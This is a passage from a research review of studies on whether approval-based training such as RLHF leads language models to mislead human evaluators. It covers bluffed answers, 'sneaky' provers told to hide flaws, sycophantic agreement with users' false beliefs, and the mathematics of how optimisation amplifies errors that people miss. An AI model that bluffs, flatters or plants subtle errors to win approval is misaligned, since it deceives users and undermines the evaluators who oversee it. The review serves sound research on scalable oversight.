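No one has measured how people respond to the rerun's outputs, although 28% of the answers were still wrong after training. Chandna and colleagues reason that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, a step that Wen and colleagues' hypothesis also includes. If reward and accuracy rise together, they argue, there is little exploitation to worry about.

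This holds for the average output but not necessarily for the wrong ones. Reward can rise because the model answers more questions correctly and because it gives more convincing arguments for its remaining wrong answers. Both can happen in the same run, and the accuracy curve would look the same whether or not the second happened.

The rate at which people accept wrong answers can rise while the total number they accept falls. Suppose that people in the rerun had accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found under the general reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers were wrong, and people would have accepted about 24 of them. After training, 28 were wrong, and people would have accepted about 20. The false positive rate after training would have to exceed 85% for people to accept more wrong answers in total than before.

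The rerun is therefore good evidence that approval training does far less harm when the model can find the right answer, but it leaves open whether such training makes individual mistakes harder to catch. It might, since the rerun's instructions called for an assertive tone and a focus on "clarity and persuasiveness". A model that has the whole story can also select real sentences that favour the wrong option, as the original model did with the Belphins. An automatic check would mark those quotations as verified, and an evaluator with three minutes could find them harder to fault than invented ones. It is equally possible that a model with access to the facts argues badly for false answers, or that the reward model's access to the story discourages selective quotation. Finding out would require human verdicts on those 28%.

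Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reward. They see no reason why it would avoid the same problems, and it is hard to find one, since that reward model was trained without the story. Evaluators' error rate also rose most with this reward, as we would expect if training with a reward model that cannot check facts leads a model to bluff.

### The code result is sturdier

The programming half has related but milder flaws. The settings allowed 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues put the share of problems that did not fit at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their detailed account. A model that receives only the start of a problem may not see the input format or the conditions a solution must meet. Programs longer than 384 tokens were also cut off, so they would usually fail the tests.

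They suggest that these limits could have produced some of the unreadable code. The model may have learned to write densely so that its programs would fit, or to add complexity to handle whatever the missing text might have required. Helper functions use up tokens, so a model under pressure to be brief might well drop them. The length limit is a weaker explanation for the extra branches and loops in the trained model's wrong programs, because those use up tokens too.

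Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the code model. They tested the published initial model on their best reconstruction of the test set and measured an accuracy of 35%, close to the original figure. They could not tell how the original team had handled overlong solutions in the first stage of training, in which the model imitates reference solutions, because the team had not released the code for that stage. In the forum version, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect on code.

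Their doubt seems right. The model saw around two thirds of the problems in full, and its reward depended on running the program. Passing two simple tests is weak evidence that a program works, but a reward model that isn't shown the story has no comparable evidence. The model could have improved its accuracy in this setup, and it did under the oracle reward. When the reward covered only the two simplest tests, approval rose and correctness hardly moved. The cut problems may have widened the gap between approval and correctness, but they are unlikely to have created it.

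### What the original researchers reply

In their reply, Wen and colleagues do not dispute the description of the code. They defend the flaws as part of the design, since an experiment on flawed supervision must include flaws. They call the result a "model organism", a term AI safety researchers borrow from biology for a model built to display a problem so they can study it.

Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story by arguing that raters with limited time cannot check every claim against a long document, and that a reward model that learns from such raters will be similarly unable to check. Much real feedback comes from people in this position, such as a user who clicks thumbs-up on a summary of a report they have not opened. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier debate experiments that withheld the same stories from judges to study how a person might supervise a model that knows more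 than they do, a problem called scalable oversight.

They defend using shortened stories by saying that popular reinforcement learning software, including the trlX library they used, commonly truncates long inputs. They concede that leading laboratories may have the computing power to train on full documents, but say that many other companies may not.

Wen and colleagues' best argument is that the models misled human evaluators without being prompted or directly rewarded for doing so. The evaluators could judge answers better than the rewards that stood in for them, because they could consult the story or write their own tests. Wen and colleagues therefore call the deception unintended. They object to labelling every pipeline with an exploitable reward as deliberate, because training on ordinary human preferences would then count as deliberate too. They add that intention is a spectrum and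 that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

This defence works better for the reward model than for the cut stories. In the debate experiments, the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Here, the model had 482 tokens and the evaluators had the whole story, so the supervisors knew more than the model. The cut therefore can't represent weak supervision, and its only defence is that truncation is common. But developers commonly use truncation to handle the occasional overlong input. A developer who learned that it had made nearly nine in ten training questions unanswerable would fix it, and a partial fix was available because Llama-2 could have taken 8.5 times as much text as it received.

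The debate precedent is also weaker than it looks. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in one of the studies Wen and colleagues cite had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Some judges could also hear two sides argue. The reward model received one argument, with no means of checking it. Its situation was closer to that of a rater who reads a single confident answer without access to a source, which does happen but is not what the debate researchers designed.

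The reply also describes the experiment differently from the paper. In the paper, Wen and colleagues said that the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted this with an earlier study whose rewards were "designed to be hacked". The reply describes the flaws as an intrinsic part of the design, and some of them as "synthetic". A reader commenting on the forum post objected that nothing in the paper had led him to see the experiment as a model organism, and that other papers cite it as a natural example of misalignment. Wen and colleagues wrote the two-test rule for the code reward themselves, knowing that it checked very little. However, the rule favoured no particular trick, while the earlier study's rewards favoured misbehaviour that the researchers could name in advance, such as flattery. This puts the experiment somewhere between natural and designed,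 whereas the paper had placed it at the natural end.

### Which claims survive

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and found no fault in how Wen and colleagues ran it, so its data still stand. The critique changes what kind of training the study's outputs represent.

The story questions do not show that RLHF itself raises approval without raising accuracy, because the model could hardly have become more accurate on material it had not received. They support a narrower finding, that when a model cannot know the answer, has to give one anyway, and is rewarded by a judge that cannot check, it learns to bluff well enough to fool people who have three minutes to check. This matters to developers because users often ask questions that models lack the information to answer, and people may rate a confident guess above an admission of ignorance. But the result doesn't establish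 how often ordinary training creates those conditions, or how large the effect would be for a model that had read the story.

For code, the original claim holds nearly unchanged, with two reservations. The reward only imitated human approval, and the length limits may have inflated the effect by an amount no one has measured.

"Unintended" is accurate if it means that nobody asked for or directly rewarded deception, but it is inaccurate to call the pipeline standard for the part of the experiment that used stories. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions. They doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on the verdicts of paid annotators. They expect the reported effects to be "significantly inflated",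 which is plausible, but their rerun collected no human judgments to test that prediction.

The critique also suggests another explanation for the failed probe. Wen and colleagues took the failure as a sign that naturally arising deception is harder to detect than the implanted kind. But a probe can only find what the model's internal activity contains. In the implanted case, a trigger signaled when to write flawed code. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes a wrong program, perhaps after training on problems with missing endings, may have no internal sign that the program is wrong. The probe may therefore have failed because there was no deception to detect.

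The story half of the evidence is statistically stronger, but its training was badly flawed. The code half had sounder training, but its result only just reached significance.

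## Do other studies with human judges find the same thing?

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment much like Wen and colleagues'. They also had people judge one model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, and scored the verdicts against a gold label. Human approval played no part in the training, which used an oracle reward that checked only the final answer, but people still made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

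### Training on the final answer alone

The task was grade-school math problems whose answer is a single number. The researchers started with a GPT-4-family model trained to imitate a variety of mathematical writing, including derivations by people, and then rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the known one. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

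The researchers gave 75 paid evaluators solutions from the initial model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They later excluded four evaluators whose verdicts were no better than chance. Each evaluator had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every version of the model. Evaluators were paid for finishing the work, not for accuracy. The campaign, which also tested the helpful solutions described below, produced 15,983 judgments.

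Evaluators could reliably tell the initial model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were less accurate on the trained model's solutions and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracy figures only in plots. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions.

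Half of the solutions were wrong at every stage, so the judges' extra errors cannot come from the trained model being wrong more often. Some could come from harder problems. The researchers dropped problems on which the model's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, and a better model solves the easy problems every time, so its sample may have been left with harder ones. A matched subset like Wen and colleagues' would rule this out.

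The accuracy figures also combine false positives with false negatives. A person with 45 seconds to judge garbled working may guess, or may reject a solution whose final number is right. The instructions asked people to judge the whole solution, but the gold label depended on the final answer, so the scoring could count a fair objection to nonsensical working as a mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outputs can become harder to judge when the reward does not favour persuasion, but not that the trained model's wrong solutions became more convincing.

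An oracle reward does not always have this effect. In Wen and colleagues' study, it raised false positives much less than the approval-like rewards did. The length of training probably matters. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped training earlier, when the model's outputs were easier to read and less accurate, but they know of no principled rule for when to stop.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

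Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. They set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores how convincing they are and was pretrained with roughly a thousandth of the prover's compute. The verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject incorrect ones, even from a prover built to fool it (soundness). In a human evaluator, a lack of completeness appears as false negatives and a lack of soundness as false positives.

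Each round of the game has two stages. The researchers first train a verifier on solutions whose correctness they know, using the Bradley-Terry model so that correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones. They then train the prover in two roles. One language model plays both, and only its instructions differ. In the helpful role, it has to explain a solution to the user. In the sneaky role, the instructions add that it should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and should not point the flaw out. The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

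- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution's correctness fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the correctness does not fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or below

A solution fits its role if it is helpful and correct or sneaky and wrong. The next round's verifier also trains on the new solutions, so a trick that fooled one verifier tends to fail against the next.

In the 45-second campaign, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the initial model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. Training for readability also limited the prover's improvement, which OpenAI puts at half of what training on correctness alone achieved. The researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes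 to reduce it by training one model to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar approach.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one was supposed to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after Alex sells 60% of them, but it rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and pressure from Alex's relatives, and never reaches 48. In a late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution is orderly, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, an error that someone without a calculator could easily miss. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

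Only a pilot study provides evidence that people did miss such flaws more often. Ten evaluators judged the sneaky solutions with a limit of one minute each, working from the earliest round to the latest over about a month. Their accuracy was fairly high but declined from round to round. In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues call this campaign potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the evaluators. Fatigue alone could produce the decline, while practice would hide part of a real decline, and the design cannot separate the two. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning. The main campaign randomized the assignment of solutions but did not include the sneaky ones.

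The pilot also included the condition most like preference optimization, in which the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score. The researchers continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were right, and they liken the setup to RLHF with an imperfect reward model. People's accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds of this training. This is weak evidence about evaluator error, because the researchers compared the rounds with one another and not with the initial model, and because the data come from the same pilot.

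Even without the pilot's problems, the sneaky prover would not be an example of unintended sophistry, because the researchers told it to mislead and rewarded it for succeeding. The more useful finding is that solutions that were easier for the small verifier model to check were also easier for people to check, although nobody had trained the verifier on human verdicts.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

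Wen and colleagues' models had to answer every story question. In ordinary use, a model can also fail to answer, and training changes how often it does. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied this in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science project BLOOM. Some were raw text predictors, while others had been "shaped up" by their developers with instruction tuning, human feedback or filtering.

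The researchers tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rescheduling a conference agenda. They phrased each item in 15 ways and used automatic rules to classify about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals, evasions and text that isn't an answer.

Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw models. They also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4 and fell less sharply, but still clearly, in the LLaMA family. When raw models avoided a question, they rarely admitted ignorance and mostly produced text that nobody could read as an answer. When shaped-up models avoided one, they were more likely to explain that they did not know, though Zhou and colleagues found this improvement inconsistent.

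The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is nine pairs of models, three from LLaMA-2 and six from BLOOM, in which the raw and shaped-up versions share the same pretraining. The shaped-up versions again avoided fewer questions and made more errors. But only the LLaMA-2 pairs involved RLHF. BLOOM's shaped-up versions learned from a large collection of instruction tasks, so preference optimization cannot be the whole explanation.

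Zhou and colleagues then tested whether people could catch the errors. Participants from the recruitment site Prolific, mostly non-experts earning £9 an hour, marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The researchers gave each item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it, based on another group's expectations. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and naming the most populous city within 27 kilometres of Toronto scores 92.

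For human checking to be a good safeguard, there should be a range of easy items on which models rarely err and people catch the few errors that remain. The researchers found such a range only for easy additions and for a wider span of anagrams. Both are simple to check. To confirm that "quoting" solves "ngiotuq", a person only has to match seven letters, however hard the word was to find. On the other tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers for even the easy items to be safe. They also did not become more suspicious as items got harder. People can recognize a difficult question, but they still often marked wrong answers to such questions as correct.

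The published curves show error by difficulty, not by model version, so they do not show whether people judged the shaped-up models' mistakes less accurately than the raw models'. But people can accept more errors even if their judgment stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a raw model answers 20 of 100 hard questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and leaves 60 unanswered. Its shaped-up successor answers 40 correctly and 50 wrongly, and leaves 10 unanswered. If people accept 40% of the wrong answers in both cases, the number of accepted errors rises from 8 to 20. Wen and colleagues' matched subset would not show this increase, because it excludes every question that the initial model did not answer.

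In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar shift in Llama models after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model played a shopping assistant, and the researchers controlled what it knew about the feature a customer wanted. When it had no information about the feature, the initial Llama-3-8B said so in 62.3% of cases and claimed in 20.9% that the product had the feature. After RLHF, these rates were 9.7% and 84.5%. When the model was told that the feature was absent or unsuitable, false positive claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

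A language model classified these claims, so the experiment measures how often the assistant misinformed customers, not how often customers would believe it. Liang and colleagues did use people to check their automatic judge on the related task of labelling rhetoric such as weasel words and misleading half-truths. Their two studies had 1,200 and 300 participants, who barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. People may often notice that a text is evasive or misleading, but these participants did not share a standard for classifying how.

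### What raters prefer

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues reported that raters favour assertive answers, and Sharma and colleagues reported that raters favour answers that agree with them. Researchers have since run more controlled tests of how an argument or an agreeable manner affects people's judgment.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used the correct answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 common-sense multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer, and five people rated how plausible the answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. In an earlier study, other people had rated the same answers without arguments. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 points on one dataset and 0.45 on the other. Arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that arguing for something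 obvious makes people doubt it.

Together, these changes reduced the gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first dataset and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second. The result resembles the one from Wen and colleagues' matched subset, where the wrong answer also stayed the same and only the argument changed. But this study involved no preference training, and participants rated plausibility instead of deciding whether an answer was correct. They also needed no special knowledge, which makes the size of the effect surprising.

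In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to find planted errors in two training scripts, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same summary of the user's misconceptions. The researchers set one up to affirm these misconceptions, while the other corrected them without being explicitly told to. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied on bad advice more often and got significantly worse results. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. Training on such ratings would not discourage the agreeable behaviour.

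Other work suggests that raters' choices are less stable than RLHF assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. When Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models, the reward signal halved only after a sixth to a third of the labels were wrong, yet accuracy on pairs of answers, the standard check on a reward model, hardly changed.

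*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that rater inconsistency leaned in a particular direction in two RLHF datasets, so it would not average out over many raters as random inconsistency largely would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Neither study has a gold label, so they show that the training signal is unreliable but not how often raters approve something false.

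In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The episode is good evidence that user feedback can reward flattery in a deployed product. But it too provides no error rate, because nobody compared the users' reactions with a trusted verdict.

### People checking newer models' work

Several recent studies do have trusted verdicts. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that state a condition a function's result must meet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, had written the assertions for an earlier study. The researchers chose 26 functions and paired each with a correct and an incorrect assertion. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one valid result. Each programmer judged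 ten assertions, spending about two minutes on each.

The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 51% and a false negative rate of 26%. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better. Those who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one.

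The gap was widest for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements two lists share. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1, but the incorrect assertion has two 1s because it keeps duplicates from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who judged the incorrect assertion noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who judged the correct one accepted it.

Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 and accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 3.99 and 62.7% without an explanation. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with explanations that matched the assertion exactly. As in the story questions, a fluent explanation could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

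Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. Each of the 36 participants received correct work, work with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and work with a defect that made the checks fail. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and others misread evidence of it.

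This resembles the coding part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Dissanayake and colleagues controlled whether a failure was visible, so their result suggests removing obvious signs of failure is enough to make people miss more errors, even if the code is no harder to read.

Experts do much better under favourable conditions. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written for competition problems. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They had official solutions for many problems and could decline to grade a proof. For much of the project, they also had an AI-written list of possible flaws.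 About 43% of the proofs were correct.

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers assumed that judges err independently with probability p, which gives 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² and an error rate of about 5%. This is close to a lower bound, because exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so disagreements alone imply an average error rate of 4.8%. Proofs that both judges got wrong would raise the error rate without lowering the agreement rate. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so both judges probably missed some errors. Still, even a true error rate of 10% would be far below that of Wen and colleagues' evaluators on short programs.

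The proof study also shows that gold labels based on final answers, like those Kirchner and colleagues used, can count flawed solutions as correct. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, but o3 lost almost 30%.

Researchers also compare models before and after training without any gold label. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert annotators compared a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. The majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the base model in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The trained model may be better, but a model that had only become more convincing could produce the same results.

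The recent studies with a gold label show that people miss many errors in AI-written work, but none compares a model before and after preference training, so they don't show that this training makes people miss more. Among the studies in the table, only Wen and colleagues' uses an approval-like reward, compares the same model before and after training, and scores human verdicts against a gold label.

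| Study | Judges and time per item | Gold label | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 35 people, 3 minutes (stories); 10 programmers, 10 minutes (code) | Untimed readers; full test suite | Same model before and after training on approval-like rewards | False positive rate up by 18 to 24 points |
| Kirchner and colleagues, correctness only | 75 people, 45 seconds | Known final answer | Same model before and after training on an oracle reward | Nearly twice as many errors |
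| Kirchner and colleagues, helpful role | Same campaign | Known final answer | Successive rounds of the game | Accuracy rose to about the initial model's level |
| Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky role | 10 people, 1 minute (flawed pilot) | Known final answer | Successive rounds of the game | Accuracy fell |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly non-experts | Known answers | Difficulty of the item | Few difficulty levels at which people reliably caught errors |
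| Palta and colleagues | 5 people per item | Dataset's correct answer | Answer with or without an argument for it | Wrong answers gained about 0.45 points out of 5 |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 students | Planted errors | Agreeable or corrective chatbot | Worse results with the agreeable one; 71% noticed no difference |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers, about 2 minutes | Formal definition, reviewed by three researchers | Correct or incorrect assertion | False positive rate 51%, false negative rate 26% |
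| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people | Planted defects | Silent or visible failure | People often missed silent defects |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 olympiad-level judges | None beyond a second judge | Nothing; one set of proofs | Error rate of about 5% or more |

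## How can training on approval move a model toward errors that people miss?

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on approval, although nobody had rewarded deception as such. Selection alone can produce this result. Preference optimization makes highly rated outputs more common, and some wrong outputs are rated highly because people overlook the mistake. Those outputs become more common relative to wrong outputs whose mistakes people notice. This can happen even if the model has no information about whether an answer is wrong or who will judge it.

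### How training reweights outputs

Developers usually keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every output the same probability as the initial model and grows as the two move apart. For each prompt, training then looks for the probabilities that maximize

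average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

The number β is the optimization pressure. A small β makes the penalty heavy and keeps the model close to where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem:

pᵦ(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × r(a)) / Z

Here p₀(a) is the initial model's probability of producing output a, r(a) is the output's reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, if one output's reward is a point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of models that follow hints, uses the same rule, under which a fixed reward for one answer adds a fixed amount to its log odds and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged.

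Best-of-n selection also reweights outputs, multiplying the probability of each by n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of the initial model's outputs that score no higher than that output. With n = 4, the top-scoring output becomes about four times as likely, and an output with a median score becomes about half as likely.

Now let h(a) be the probability that an evaluator accepts output a. The false positive rate F is the average of h over the wrong outputs, using the new probabilities. Z cancels, and two lines give the result:

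F(β) = Σ p₀(a) exp(β r(a)) h(a) / Σ p₀(a) exp(β r(a))

F′(β) = E[r h] − E[r] E[h] = Cov(r, h)

The sums run over the wrong outputs to one prompt, and E is the average over the wrong outputs that the model produces at pressure β. The second line follows from the quotient rule, since differentiating exp(β r) brings down a factor of r. So as pressure grows, the false positive rate changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and human acceptance. The covariance is positive if people tend to accept wrong outputs more often when their rewards are above average. Shapira and colleagues prove the same identity for any bounded property of a model's outputs.

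The result holds for one prompt at a time, so checking it against data requires a matched subset like Wen and colleagues'.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Inaccurate evaluators alone do not make the false positive rate rise. Suppose people accept every wrong output with the same probability, say 30%. Then h is constant, its covariance with any reward is zero, and the false positive rate stays at 30% however much developers optimize. Nothing in these verdicts would train a reward model to score one wrong output above another.

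The false positive rate rises when human mistakes are systematic, meaning that people accept some wrong outputs more often than others. The outputs they accept more often are hard to judge, in the sense that a given evaluator, with given time and information, errs on them unusually often. If the reward equals h, the probability of acceptance, then the covariance between the reward and h among the wrong outputs becomes the variance of h, which is never negative. The more the wrong outputs differ in how easily people catch them, the faster the false positive rate rises.

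Collecting more ratings cancels out random mistakes but not the ones raters share, and the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study shared some of theirs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the conditions under which people annotate can shift their judgments in the same direction, and the reward model may learn this shift as if it were a preference.

### A worked example

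Suppose 50% of an initial model's outputs are correct, 40% are obviously wrong, and 10% are subtly wrong. People accept 90% of the correct outputs, 20% of the obviously wrong ones, and 90% of the subtly wrong ones. The reward imitates approval, so it scores correct and subtly wrong outputs equally and obviously wrong ones lower.

Training multiplies the weight of the correct and the subtly wrong outputs by 6. (If the reward is the acceptance rate, this takes a β of about 2.6.) The weights of 50, 40 and 10 become 300, 40 and 60, and dividing them by their total of 400 gives the second column of figures below. In the last column, accuracy stays at 50% and only the wrong outputs are reweighted.

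| | Initial model | After training | After training, accuracy stuck at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Obviously wrong | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Subtly wrong | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Human approval | 62% | 83% | 76% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | 17 | 15.5 | 31 |
| False positive rate | 34% | 62% | 62% |
| Evaluation error rate | 22% | 23% | 36% |

When accuracy can rise, the trained model is much more accurate, and people accept slightly fewer wrong outputs in total. Its remaining mistakes are harder to catch, because 60% of them are subtle, up from 20%. The overall error rate barely reflects this. Even if the factor of 6 grew without limit, the error rate would approach only 23.3%, while the false positive rate would approach 90%.

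The last column describes a model that can't determine the answer, as with most of the shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It can't give more correct answers, but it can still replace clumsy mistakes with plausible ones. The false positive rate again reaches 62%, but this time the damage is visible in the error rate, which rises from 22% to 36%. Approval rises in both cases.

Wen and colleagues' results look more like the last column of the table, since approval and the error rate both rose while accuracy hardly moved. This is weak evidence for the selection argument, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern and the table's numbers are invented.

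### When optimization strengthens agreement with false beliefs

Agreeing with a user's mistake can be a subtle error of a particular kind, since someone who already holds the belief is unlikely to object. Shapira and colleagues apply the reweighting formula to prompts in which the user signals a false belief. They divide the possible outputs into those that agree with the user and those that don't. If p is the initial share of agreeing outputs, they find that

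change in that share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β r) among the agreeing outputs and m₀ is the same average among the others. Training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The formula also reproduces the shift in the worked example. Among the wrong outputs, p is 0.2 for the subtle ones, m₁ is 6, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2, so their share grows by 0.4, from 20% to 60%.

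The factor p × (1 − p) is small when a model has firm knowledge, so training has little error to amplify. A model that agrees with a false belief 1% of the time would reach only about 6% under the same factor of 6.

Under weak pressure (small β), training increases agreement if agreeing outputs score higher on average. Strong pressure can reverse this effect, because exp(β r) gives much more weight to rare outputs with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing output scores 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and 10% score 5. The corrections average 0.5, so weak pressure increases agreement. Above a β of about 0.3, the corrections that score 5 carry enough weight that training reduces agreement.

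Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to raters' choices between an agreeing output and a correcting one, the only comparisons that can create it. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing output, then average these over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive.

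A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee that the average log-odds favor it. If raters choose 90% of the agreeing outputs over corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. The average log-odds are still slightly negative because the few outputs that almost always lose lower the average so much.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions with a planted mistake, such as a wrong answer that the user suggests with the words "but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

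The measured gap may partly reflect tone. The researchers produced the two sets of responses with different instructions, one of which asked the model to support the user, and did not control for length or warmth. The experiment also measures agreement, not human error, since nobody judged whether the selected answers were true.

The theory does not explain why raters would favour agreement. They may share the user's misconception. The researchers therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as when users click thumbs-up. They did not test this, but it would be easy to do so by having each prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same answers.

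They also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase, a penalty of (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) on agreeing outputs. In the worked example, a penalty of the same form on subtly wrong outputs would exactly cancel the factor of 6. Applying it requires a detector for subtle errors during training, and developers who had one could instead show evaluators the errors it flagged.

The results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and exact optimization. If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds can give the wrong direction, and the researchers construct a four-output case where this happens. The prediction still holds if the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors in fitting their choices.

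### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People also misjudge outputs because they don't see some of the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI system that takes a series of steps while the evaluator sees only a partial record, such as a log file. The evaluator infers from each record what probably happened and prefers the record with the higher expected value. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns how valuable the steps appear to be, and training maximizes that apparent value. The same holds for DPO, which maximizes an implicit reward that fits the same preferences.

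For any series of steps, the overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds actual value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Averaged over everything a model does, they satisfy

overestimation − underestimation = apparent value − actual value

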